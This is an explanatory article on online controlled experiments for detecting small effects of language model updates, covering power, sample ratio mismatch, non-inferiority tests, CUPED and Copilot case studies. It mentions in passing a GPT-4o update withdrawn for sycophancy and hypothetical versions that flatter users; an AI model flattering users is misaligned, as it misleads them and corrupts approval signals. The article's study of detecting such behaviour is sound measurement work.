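# Online controlled experiments for detecting small effects of language model changes

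## What is an online controlled experiment, and what would it have to find in a new model version?

In an online controlled experiment, usually called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users of a live product to different versions and compares their outcomes. The control arm is the group of users that keeps the current version, and the treatment arm is the group that gets the new one. Software logs users' actions, such as visits, clicks, purchases or messages, and analysts use the logs to calculate metrics, the averages and rates that they compare between arms. Search engines, online shops and social networks use the method to judge changes to layout, ranking and loading speed, and companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use it to judge new model versions. A model version here means a particular set of trained weights together with the system prompt (the operator's standing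 instructions, placed before every conversation) and the settings used to serve it.

Engineers developed online controlled experiments to test changes such as a new button colour, which is a single, known alteration that is the same on every page. A new model version can word every reply differently, and the difference that matters may be unintended and appear in only a small share of conversations. For example, the model might flatter users somewhat more or put a line of code in the wrong place. An experiment can detect such a difference only if it affects a metric the experiment measures.

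### From farm plots to search engines

Ronald Fisher laid the statistical foundations of controlled experiments in the 1920s at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) opens with examples of how web companies have used them. At Amazon, Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was already in a shopper's cart. A marketing vice-president thought it would distract people from paying and forbade further work. Linden ran the experiment anyway, the recommendations performed far better, and Amazon launched them. Google tested 41 shades of blue on its results pages, to the frustration of its visual design lead, and ran hundreds of experiments that led to a new ad-ranking mechanism in 2011. In 2012, an employee at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the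 line of text beneath them. The idea stayed in the backlog for more than six months. When a developer tested it on live users, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

The scale of experimentation at Bing surprised even Paras Chopra, the founder of a company that sells testing software. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) quotes him calling 200 concurrent experiments on one product "simply incredible".

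These stories are unusual. Bing now runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that a simple change produces a gain like the ad headline's only once every few years. Most progress comes from improvements of 0.1% to 2%. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people, aims to raise its overall evaluation criterion by a total of 2% a year across everything it ships. This criterion is the measure, or stated combination of measures, that a team uses to judge whether an experiment succeeded. The team counts each change towards the target only at the size measured in a repeat experiment. At Microsoft, only about one idea in three improved the metric it was designed to improve. The method developed where most effects were small and many ideas failed, and the same can fairly be said of incremental model updates.

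### Why random assignment permits a causal reading

Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less often, so errors are correlated with lower cancellation rates even though they don't cause people to stay. Comparing people who chose a new chatbot model from a menu with people who did not would be misleading in the same way if enthusiasts were the first to choose it.

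With random assignment, neither users nor staff choose which version a user gets. Software typically applies a hash function, a fixed scrambling rule, to each user's identifier and picks the arm from the result. A user therefore gets the same version on every visit, and nothing else about the user affects the assignment. Apart from chance differences, the users in the two arms are alike in habits, language and every other trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. Both arms also run over the same days, so a holiday or a news event affects both. A difference in averages between the arms can then be explained only by the version or by chance in the assignment.

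The randomization unit is what the software assigns to a version, usually the user. A company can assign pages or sessions instead, which makes the test more sensitive for some metrics. But then one person may see both versions, and the analyst can no longer compute outcomes per user, such as visits per week.

### How much of a difference could be luck

The experiment estimates the average treatment effect, which is the difference between a user's outcome under the new version and under the old one, averaged over all users. Suppose that, of four users, two would return for one more day under the new version, one would return for one day fewer, and one would be unaffected. The average treatment effect is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25 days. This average doesn't show that one of the four is worse off. Nobody can observe the effect directly, because each user gets only one version. The standard estimate,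 given in Kohavi and Longbotham's *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), is the mean of the treatment arm minus the mean of the control arm. Over many random splits, that difference averages out to the true effect.

Suppose a company gives an old chatbot model to 10,000 users (the control arm) and a new one to another 10,000 (the treatment arm). The following week, 50.0% of users in the control arm and 51.5% in the treatment arm return, so the estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points.

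The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect if the company repeated the experiment many times, splitting users at random each time. For the difference between two percentages, it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share in each arm and n is the number of users in that arm. Here it is about 0.71 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range of plausible effects. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.1 to 2.9 points. The 95% is the procedure's long-run success rate, so about 19 of every 20 intervals that an honest analyst reports this way contain the true effect.

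The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same effect. In the example, the estimate lies 2.12 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.034, so if the models were equivalent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3.4% of the time. This is not the probability that the new model makes no difference, which can't be calculated without further assumptions.

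The significance level is a threshold, usually 5%, that the analyst sets beforehand. A p-value below it counts as significant, as the one in the example does. The threshold is also the rate of false alarms, so a team that tested 100 changes that had no effect, on one metric each, would expect about five significant results at the 5% level.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. With 10,000 users in each arm and a 5% significance level, the experiment above has a power of about 81% if the true effect is 2 points, but only 11% if it is half a point. Power also depends on the metric. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example in which 100,000 users over two weeks may be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another.

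### Two checks on the machinery

These calculations assume that the assignment and logging work. A company can check this with an A/A test, which splits users into two arms and gives both the same version. Any significant result is then a false alarm, and at the 5% level about 5% of A/A tests should produce one. Around ten false alarms in 200 tests are normal, but forty would mean that something is wrong, perhaps that the standard errors are too small. This can happen when the company assigns users to arms but analyzes messages as if each were an independent observation. Messages from one person resemble each other, so fifty of them carry less information than fifty messages from different people. The mistake is easy to make with chatbot logs because they contain many more messages than people.

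The other check compares the number of users in each arm with the planned split. If the design calls for an equal split and the arms differ in size by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. A chi-square test, which compares observed counts with planned ones, gives the p-value. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a browser extension, gives the example of 600 and 400 users where the plan was 500 and 500, for which the p-value is about 0.00000000025. The ratio alone is not enough to identify a mismatch, because the p-value also depends on the number of users. Sixty users against forty is the same ratio, but the p-value is about 0.046, which is little cause for concern. Among a million users, a split of 50.2% to 49.8% looks small but has a p-value of about 0.00006.

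A few missing users can distort a result if they are the ones the change affected most. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test in which the news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards on its image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement unexpectedly fell, and the arms failed the ratio check. The new carousel had engaged some users so much that a filter for automated traffic mistook them for bots and deleted them. When the team corrected this, the result reversed. The same problem could arise with a model that provokes unusually long or rapid conversations. Microsoft hides an experiment's results until it passes the check, at a strict threshold of p < 0.0005, and found a mismatch in about 6% of its tests. LinkedIn once found one in about 10% of the experiments it analysed on a subset of users.

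### Where a live test falls in the release of a model

A new model version reaches a live test late in its evaluation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025, describes the process for ChatGPT. A candidate model first goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk with the model and judge how it feels. Safety evaluations follow, some of which can block a launch. OpenAI then runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, it releases the model to everyone, watches early usage, and can roll back to the previous version.

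*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams on the assistant that suggests edits as programmers type, describes a longer screening process. The teams save a snapshot of the model every 100 training steps and test each one on 19 cases that represent known failures. Snapshots that do well are tested on four larger offline benchmarks. The best of those move on to internal use and human evaluation studies, and the few that remain go into live experiments. Each experiment splits a small fraction of eligible users equally between the arms and runs for 5 to 14 days, usually at least a week to cover both weekdays and weekends. None of the reported experiments had a sample ratio mismatch.

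The teams deploy a candidate only if it achieves the improvement they were after and shows no statistically significant loss on any guardrail metric, a measure that a new version must not worsen whatever else it improves. They also warn that the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two models are equivalent. In the invented chatbot example, if the two arms had differed by 0.5 points, the interval would have run from −0.9 to 1.9, so a loss of almost a full point would have remained possible. The teams therefore also check the width of each interval, and delay deployment when the results are too uncertain to rule out harm.

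Because of the order of these steps, the company does most of its examination of the model's behavior before the live test, on prompts it has picked or recorded. In the live test, a random sample of real users ask the candidate whatever they want, and the company mostly measures how they respond.

### Engagement metrics and behaviour metrics

An engagement metric measures how much people use or approve of a product, such as days active, messages sent or thumbs-up ratings. A behaviour metric measures what the model does, such as the share of replies that flatter the user or state a falsehood. Research on A/B tests has mostly concerned engagement. In *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, Fabijan and colleagues (2019) credit the method with detecting small causal changes in user behaviour, which is distinct from the model's behaviour.

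Engagement is easy to measure because every click and visit is already logged. The length of a model's replies and the time it takes to produce them are just as easy to measure. To measure flattery or falsehood, a person or a classifier has to read the conversations and judge them. Without that step, an experiment with ten million users can estimate the change in thumbs-up ratings very precisely but can't estimate the change in flattery, and adding more users won't help. The analyst can't infer the change in flattery from the ratings either, because a rise in approval is equally consistent with a more accurate model and a more flattering one.

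In the first phase of the work described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, for example, the live experiment was precise enough to establish a 6.77% reduction in the time before a suggestion appears. It showed no significant loss in suggestions accepted or in characters that programmers accepted and kept. During the same phase, internal testers noticed that the model sometimes wrote the correct code but inserted it a line or more away from where it belonged, such as putting a password field before the email field instead of after it. Neither the existing offline benchmarks nor the live experiments had detected this fault, so the teams built the set of 19 cases to measure it directly.

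A behaviour bad enough to matter can often go undetected in engagement metrics because its effect is averaged over all users. Kohavi, Tang and Xu point out that a 5% improvement for 10% of users amounts to roughly 0.5% over all users, and harmful model behaviour can be far rarer than that. Suppose a new version harms 0.01% of its users, and all of them would have returned the next week but now don't. The return rate falls by 0.01 percentage points. In the invented experiment with 10,000 users per arm, the standard error was 0.71 points, about 70 times as large. With a million users per arm, it would be 0.071 points, still about seven times the effect.

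Yet in the largest products, 0.01% of users is still a lot of people. By OpenAI's own count, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as Sam Altman said at the company's developer conference in September 2026 (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). A behaviour that reaches 0.01% of them reaches 120,000 people a week. Measuring the behaviour directly removes the dilution, but the behaviour is still rare. A treatment arm of 10,000 users would contain one affected person on average, and would have about a 37% chance of containing none.

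## How small a difference can a live test of a model detect?

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a published test of two landing pages. On the old page, 3 of 82 visitors converted (took the action the site wanted), compared with 12 of 75 on the new page. The test's publisher reported a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that the test had about 3% power, and they don't believe the result. In tens of thousands of tests at four companies, they had never seen a change improve conversions by anywhere near that much. The site would have needed about 42,000 visitors per arm, based on a rule of thumb, to detect a 10% improvement, which would already be large.

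### The sample-size rule

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. We write δ for this difference, n for the number of users in each arm, and σ for the standard deviation of the metric, which measures how much the metric varies between users.

Each arm's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, then, the true effect has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which practitioners round to

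n = 16σ²/δ² users per arm.

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the same formula. The exact expression in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adds a term for significant results in the wrong direction, but at 80% power these occur in about one in a million tests.

Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. The analyst has to choose δ before the test. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends basing it on earlier experiments or, failing that, on the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

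In the invented chatbot test with 10,000 users per arm and a 50% return rate, σ is 0.5 and the minimum detectable effect is 2 percentage points. The observed difference of 1.5 points was still significant, because an observed difference only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points. But if the true effect were 1.4 points, the result would not be significant half the time.

For a yes-or-no metric, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of users with a "yes". If 1% of users meet some unwanted behaviour during the test and the new version raises this by a twentieth, to 1.05%, then σ² is 0.0099, δ is 0.0005, and the rule gives about 630,000 users per arm. If the behaviour affects 0.1% of users and rises by a twentieth, the rule gives about 6.4 million per arm. In both cases the control arm contains roughly 6,400 affected people and the treatment arm about 320 more, so the ability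 to detect a given proportional increase depends on how many affected people the test includes. Large increases are far easier to detect, and if the new version doubled the 1% rate, about 2,300 users per arm would be enough.

A test with 6.4 million users in each arm would involve about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and few other products have enough users to run it. The calculation assumes that the company identifies every affected user correctly, but a judge model (a language model or classifier that labels conversations) will make some mistakes.

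### Why live data are noisier

For a metric such as messages sent, the rule is more useful in relative terms. Detecting a change of a fraction r in the average μ requires n = 16(σ/μ)²/r² users per arm. If the standard deviation σ equals the average, detecting a 1% change requires 160,000 users per arm. If a few very heavy users raise the standard deviation to three times the average, it requires 1.44 million.

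Heavy users also make the bell curve a poor approximation for the distribution of a metric's average, unless the test is large. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) recommend at least 355 × s² users per arm, where s is the metric's skewness, a measure of how lopsided its distribution is. Revenue per user at Bing had a skewness of 17.9, which called for 114,000 users, and a test of that size could detect only changes of 4.4% or more. Capping revenue at $10 per user per week reduced the skewness to about 5 and let the same number of users reveal a change 30% smaller, but changes in spending above the cap no longer registered. Analysts can also remove some of the variance by adjusting for each user's behavior before the test.

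If each user has m conversations and the correlation between two conversations of the same user is ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the conversations were independent. This multiplier is called the design effect. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, it is 2.9, so each user provides as much information as about seven independent conversations. At that correlation, a user never provides as much information as more than ten, however long the test runs. Recruiting more users therefore helps more than collecting more conversations from the same ones.

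Users differ in how many conversations they have. The delta method accounts for this when approximating the variance of a ratio, such as flattering conversations divided by all conversations. Let S be a user's number of flattering conversations, N the user's total, and R the overall rate. For each user, the analyst calculates S − R × N, the difference between the user's number of flattering conversations and the number expected at the overall rate. The variance of the metric is approximately the variance of these differences across users, divided by the number of users and by the square of the average N.

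Zhou and colleagues work through an example in which a shop assigns users to arms but measures the share of sessions that end in a purchase. Their toy data have five users and 21 sessions, 13 of them with a purchase. One user bought in 8 of 10 sessions and another in 1 of 5, compared with the 6.2 and 3.1 expected from the overall rate. To detect a rise of 5 percentage points, the delta method gives 949 users per arm, or about 3,986 sessions. The standard formula, which treats sessions as independent, gives 1,440 sessions. In one of their real experiments, the required duration on 10% of daily traffic was one week under the standard formula and four weeks under the corrected one.

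The 1.96 in the rule is also too low if a company assigns a small number of very unequal units, such as cities or corporate customers. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), a paper on tests in online marketplaces, recommends a larger cut-off in this case, because a few big units can leave a test with much less independent information than the number of units suggests.

Dilution can increase the number of users a test needs more than any of the factors above. Suppose that a new version differs from the old one only in its answers to medical questions, and that 5% of users ask one during the test. The average effect over all users is then a twentieth of the effect on those who ask, so the test needs 400 times as many users as it would if everyone asked. If the analyst compares only the users who asked a medical question, the effect stays at full size, and the test needs 20 times as many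 users to find enough of them. This works only if the new version cannot influence who enters the comparison. The analyst can safely select users by their first message of the test, but not by the model's replies, because the two versions reply differently and selecting on replies would undo the random assignment. For a general update that may alter any reply, the company often has no list of affected requests to select on.

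The model adds randomness because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example from offline evaluation in which scoring ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. These figures imply that about three quarters of the variance in the one-answer design came from the model's sampling. A live user normally gets one reply to a request, so the company cannot average the randomness away like this. It also doesn't need to correct for it separately, because a σ estimated from the variation between users in past logs already includes it.

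### Ten million shoppers

*PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test large enough to detect effects below 1%. PageLLM is a language model trained to choose and order the products on a page of search results. A commercial shopping site used it for half of its traffic, assigned by user, in a test that ran for more than a week and reached over 10 million people. The value of goods sold rose by 0.44%, the click-through rate by 0.14%, purchases per user by 1.01% and the share of sessions with a purchase by 0.24%, all significant at the 1% level. Failed sessions fell by 0.08%, which was not significant.

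These results are about as precise as the rule predicts. With 5 million users per arm, the minimum detectable effect is 0.18% for a metric whose standard deviation equals its average. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but for a change of 0.14% to be significant at the 1% level, its standard error must have been below about 0.055%.

It is less clear what the shop tested. Wang and colleagues write that the treatment arm got the full language model, but also that the shop could keep its existing hardware because it used a page-quality score from a separate part of the system as an extra ranking signal during the rollout. The live metrics all describe shoppers. Wang and colleagues measured the variety and redundancy of the model's pages only offline, so the test gives no estimate of how those properties changed for real customers.

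### Twenty-four candidates for GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's experiments on Copilot are closer to an ordinary model update. Copilot's inline suggestions used to come from three models: one completed code at the cursor, one proposed edits a few lines away, and one proposed edits farther off. In Phase 1 the teams merged the two editing models, and in Phase 2 they trained the merged model to complete code as well. They mainly wanted a simpler system that matched the old one's quality, so they hoped to see no change in most metrics.

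They tested 14 candidates on live users in Phase 1 and 10 in Phase 2, with a fresh random sample each time. They stopped four tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear losses. Some metrics count the suggestions each user saw, accepted, dismissed or ignored. Others count the characters, up to 35,000 per user, that remained in the file 30 seconds and 5 minutes after the user accepted them. The remaining metrics cover the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days, the delay, and the amount of text the model produced.

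The table compares the final candidate of each phase with the system in production at the time. Each result is a percentage change, shown with the half-width of its 95% interval.

| Metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2, model only | Phase 2, model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | −2.63 ± 9.35 | +2.92 ± 7.50 | +4.43 ± 7.41 |
| Suggestions dismissed | +16.00 ± 19.10 | +12.24 ± 12.20 | −10.06 ± 9.85 |
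| Characters kept after 30 seconds | +2.94 ± 9.08 | −13.27 ± 7.45 | −3.25 ± 5.67 |
| Users accepting on two or more days | −2.50 ± 4.31 | +2.04 ± 3.96 | +2.93 ± 2.50 |
| Time to display | −6.77 ± 1.98 | −10.82 ± 1.59 | −11.00 ± 1.12 |

A half-width is 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80, so multiplying the half-width by 1.43 gives the minimum detectable effect. For accepted suggestions in the last column, that is about 10.6%. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* doesn't state how many users took part, but detecting a 1% change in that metric would have taken about 112 times as many. Delay varies much less between users relative to its average, so the same test could detect a 1.6% change in delay.

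In Phase 2, the teams first removed the separate completion model and used the Phase 1 model in its place without further training. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.45%, a drop that was easy to see. After training on completions, the final candidate no longer reduced acceptances, but users dismissed more suggestions and kept fewer characters. The teams then kept the same model and changed the editor software so that it supplied a better guess at the start of each reply to speed up generation, showed text as it arrived, displayed edits as simple insertions where possible, and stopped ignored suggestions from coming back in another form. With these changes, dismissals were 10.06% lower than under the old system, and the loss of kept characters was no longer significant.

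The drop in dismissals was probably due mostly to the editor. In a separate comparison with the model held fixed, blocking the return of ignored suggestions reduced dismissals by 22.40%. Together, the two estimates suggest that without this change the new system would have had about 16% more dismissals than the old one.

The 10.06% reduction in dismissals is also weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.0453, and it is one of 12 metrics. If 12 independent metrics had no true effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of metrics, which lowers it to 0.0042 here. The shorter delay is still easily significant at that threshold, but the reduction in dismissals is not, and neither is the rise in users who accepted suggestions on several days (p = 0.0217). The correction also doesn't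 account for the 24 candidates. The teams acknowledge that the published results come from the same experiments they used to choose the winners, which tends to inflate the estimates.

Tests with this level of precision did not detect the misplaced insertions that internal testers noticed. These appeared in the second round of Phase 1, along with duplicated code and too many suggestions, in two candidates that had passed every numerical check. No live metric recorded where an edit landed. If a programmer accepted a misplaced line and moved it by hand, the number of acceptances would have risen and the number of characters kept might have fallen slightly. If the fault had reduced kept characters by 2%, a test with an interval of ±9% would have been unlikely to detect it. The teams corrected the fault by training on 355 repaired examples, repeated five times, with an additional automatic grader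 that checked only for this error.

The teams could not show that their offline tests predicted live results. They compared offline scores with live changes within each phase for the 20 candidates whose tests ran to completion. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most promising benchmark used a judge model to assess whether users would accept or reject a suggestion. Candidates with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer live dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 in Phase 1 and −0.45 in Phase 2, though the interval for Phase 2 ran from −0.92 to +0.34. On another benchmark, higher scores went with more dismissals. Scores on the 19 known failure cases had almost no correlation with the characters users kept.

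This is too little evidence to dismiss the benchmarks. Each correlation is based on at most ten candidates, and with ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even before correction. The live results are also noisy enough to weaken the correlation even for a benchmark that measured exactly the right thing.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

In Phase 1, the Copilot teams reported no significant regression in dismissed suggestions. The estimate was a 16% increase, with an interval from −3% (a slight improvement) to +35%. A rule that approves any version without a significant loss would have approved this one. Such a rule also rewards small experiments, because a loss is less likely to be significant in a test with fewer users. The teams also considered the width of their intervals, but they set no numerical limit.

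In a non-inferiority test, the company states a margin before the experiment, which is the largest loss it will accept on a metric. The null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least this margin. The company can reject this hypothesis and declare the new version non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A small, noisy experiment makes the new version less likely to pass, because a wide interval will usually cross the margin.

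With a margin of 5%, the final Copilot system would have passed on accepted suggestions, where the interval runs from −3.0% to +11.8%. It would have failed on characters kept after 30 seconds, where the interval reaches −8.9%. Neither change was significant. In a very large experiment, a version can pass despite a significant loss. For example, a loss of 0.3% with an interval of ±0.2% is significant but passes a 1% margin. To claim that two versions are equivalent, the company needs a margin on each side of zero, and the whole interval must lie between them.

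The sample-size rule also applies here, with the margin in place of δ. If the two versions are equal, a test needs 16σ²/margin² users per arm for an 80% chance of establishing non-inferiority. To show that a behaviour affecting 1% of users has not risen by a twentieth or more, a company needs about 630,000 users per arm, the same number it would need to detect such a rise.

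## How much noise can a user's earlier behaviour remove?

A company that has no more users to recruit can still detect smaller effects if it lowers σ², the variance between users in the sample-size rule. Much of this variance is predictable from users' earlier behaviour. Someone who opened a chatbot every day last week will probably open it often this week under either version, and someone who came once probably won't. These differences aren't caused by the new version, but they add noise to the averages of both arms. Variance reduction removes the predictable part from the metric before the analyst compares the arms.

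### The CUPED adjustment

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method that major experimentation platforms have since adopted. They named it CUPED, for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. Let Y be a user's outcome during the test, and let X be a covariate, a variable that helps to predict Y. In CUPED, X comes from before the test, and it is often the same metric over the preceding weeks. The analyst replaces each user's Y with

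Y − θ(X − X̄),

where X̄ is the average of X over all users in both arms and θ is a number that the analyst chooses. A user who was more active than average before the test has some of this week's activity subtracted, and a user who was less active has some added.

The variance of the adjusted outcome is var(Y) − 2θ cov(Y, X) + θ² var(X), where the covariance, cov(Y, X), measures how far the two variables rise and fall together. This is a parabola in θ, and its lowest point is at

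θ = cov(Y, X)/var(X),

which is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of Y against X. With this θ, the variance that remains is

(1 − ρ²) var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

The adjustment doesn't bias the estimated effect. It shifts the estimate by θ times the difference in average X between the arms, and that difference averages to zero over many random splits because the software assigned users at random after X was fixed. This holds for any fixed θ, even if the relationship between X and Y isn't linear. Estimating θ from the experiment's own data adds a small error, which is negligible in large samples.

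Suppose a company compares days active per week between two arms of 10,000 users each. The standard deviation is 2 days, and the correlation between one week and the next is 0.7. During the test, the treatment arm averages 3.03 days and the control arm 3.00. The difference of 0.03 is about one standard error, so it is not statistically significant. But in the week before the test, the treatment arm averaged 2.97 days and the control arm 3.00, so the treatment arm happened to get slightly less active users. With θ = 0.7, the adjusted difference is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.051 days. The adjustment also reduces the standard error from 0.028 to 0.020, and the result is now significant.

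At Bing, Deng and colleagues reduced variance by about 50%, which gave the same power with half the users or half the duration. A 50% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks at lower correlations. Its third column uses the earlier example, in which an unadjusted test needed 160,000 users per arm to detect a 1% change.

| Correlation between X and Y | Variance removed | Users needed per arm | Interval narrower by |
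|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 158,400 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 145,600 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 120,000 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 81,600 | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 30,400 | 56.4% |

### The same adjustment as a regression

Statisticians had long made a similar correction by regression adjustment. They fit a linear equation that predicts Y from the arm and X, and take the coefficient on the arm as the estimated effect. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that this equation is right. In 2008 the statistician David Freedman showed that if it is wrong, the adjusted estimate can be less precise than the plain difference in averages, and the usual standard error can be wrong too.

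Lin (2012) found in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* that both problems are easy to fix in large samples by fitting a separate slope in each arm and using a standard error that doesn't assume equal variances. The adjustment then can't reduce precision in such samples, however poorly a straight line fits the data. Lin explains why with an old example in which a researcher wanted the average area of a plant's leaves. Measuring area was slow, so he weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a few. If the measured leaves were lighter than average, he could raise his estimate accordingly. Each arm of an experiment is likewise a sample of all the users, and the analyst knows X for every user.

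Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023) showed in *From Augmentation to Decomposition* that CUPED with the best θ is equivalent to Lin's version in large samples. Ordinary regression, which fits a single slope to everyone, does just as well when the arms are equal in size. But companies often give a new model to a small fraction of users first. If the treatment arm has 1% of the users in the comparison, ordinary regression gives 99% of the weight to the control arm's covariance, while the best θ gives 99% to the treatment arm's, because the smaller arm's average is noisier. Deng, Hagar and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter little unless the arms are very unequal and the new version also changes how X relates to Y.

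Lin still sees two reasons to also report the unadjusted difference. It is easier to understand, and it leaves the analyst no room to try several sets of covariates and publish the most favourable result. A company can also prevent this by committing to a set of covariates before the test.

### Predicting the outcome by machine learning

CUPED in its simplest form fits a straight line to one covariate. An analyst can also use a machine-learning model to combine many covariates into a prediction of Y, then use that prediction as X. *Improving Experimental Power through Control Using Predictions as Covariate (CUPAC)* (Li, 2020) describes how the delivery company DoorDash did this for delivery times. A delivery has no earlier value, so the company predicted its duration from the restaurant's past preparation times, the past availability of couriers and the expected travel time. The predictions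 are safe to use as long as the treatment affects none of these inputs. DoorDash ran switchback tests, in which a whole market alternates between two versions over time, and the predictions let it shorten them by more than 25% without losing power.

At first, the online marketplace Etsy used CUPED with three covariates, which removed 7% of the variance on average. According to Etsy's *Reducing experiment duration with predicted control variates*, switching to CUPAC with more than 100 covariates raised this to 27%, enough to end a typical 10-day test after 7 days. The reduction ranged from 2% to 77% across metrics and experiments. Visits were easier to predict than purchases, because people's browsing is more regular than their buying.

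If a flexible model learns from the same users whose outcomes it predicts, it may memorize each user's Y, including whatever the treatment added, and subtracting the prediction would then subtract part of the effect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, prevent this by cross-fitting. Their method, MLRATE, splits the users into two halves at random, trains one model on each half, and uses each model to predict outcomes only for the half it has not seen. It then enters the predictions into Lin's regression instead of subtracting them directly. If the predictions are useless, the regression gives them almost no weight, and in a large sample the result is no less precise than the plain difference. MLRATE requires only that the model converge to some stable prediction rule as the data grow, even if that rule is incorrect.

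Guo and colleagues tested MLRATE on 48 Facebook metrics in simulated A/A tests with about 400,000 users each. It reduced variance by 72 to 74% on average compared with the plain difference in means, but by only 19% compared with an adjustment for the metric's own earlier values. For most of these metrics, that simpler adjustment already provided most of the benefit. Etsy gained more from the additional covariates, probably because past purchases alone predict next week's purchases poorly.

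### Predicting a behaviour metric

The results above come from search, deliveries, shopping and social media. For a behaviour metric such as flattery, X could be the share of a user's conversations that a judge model flagged in the month before the test. The company would have to keep those conversations and run the judge on them, an extra cost that it doesn't have with clicks.

A user's earlier conversations can predict a common behaviour well if there are enough of them. Suppose that the correlation between any two conversations of the same user is r = 0.1, as in the earlier example of the design effect, and that this holds between conversations before and during the test. If each user has m conversations in each period, the correlation between the two averages is

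ρ = mr/(1 + (m − 1)r).

With 20 conversations in each period, ρ is 0.69 and CUPED removes 48% of the variance. Each user then provides as much information as about 13 independent conversations, compared with seven without CUPED. With only two conversations in each period, ρ is 0.18 and CUPED removes 3%. CUPED can reduce the variance of a behaviour metric as much as it did for the metrics at Bing, but mostly among heavy users, and only if the judge labels many of their conversations. Labelling errors weaken the correlation further.

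Rare behaviours are much harder to predict. Suppose that 1% of users meet some unwanted behaviour each week, and that all of them come from a tenth of users who each have a 10% chance of meeting it. In any week, 90% of these vulnerable users don't meet the behaviour, and 90% of those who do won't meet it the following week. Although the risk is concentrated in a tenth of users, the correlation between the two weeks is only 0.09, so CUPED removes 0.8% of the variance. In the earlier example that needed about 630,000 users per arm, it would reduce the number needed by about 5,000. Even perfect knowledge of who belongs to the vulnerable tenth would remove only 9% of the variance, because chance decides which of them meet the behaviour in a given week. A machine-learning model trained on users' histories could therefore remove at most 9%.

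New users have no history, so the analyst can give each of them the average X and add a covariate that marks them as new. This is safe because both values are fixed before assignment. But the adjustment removes almost none of the variance in new users' outcomes. If 40% of users are new and CUPED removes 49% of the variance among the rest, it removes about 29% overall, provided that the two groups have similar averages and variances.

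### Using data from inside the experiment

Data collected during the test exist for every user, including new ones, and often predict the outcome better than data from weeks earlier. They are also riskier to use, because the treatment may already have changed them. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (Lin and Crespo, 2024, revised March 2026) explains when an analyst can use them. Lin and Crespo first predict the outcome Y from earlier data, as in CUPAC. They then regress the residual on a variable Z measured during the test and subtract γZ, where γ is the slope.

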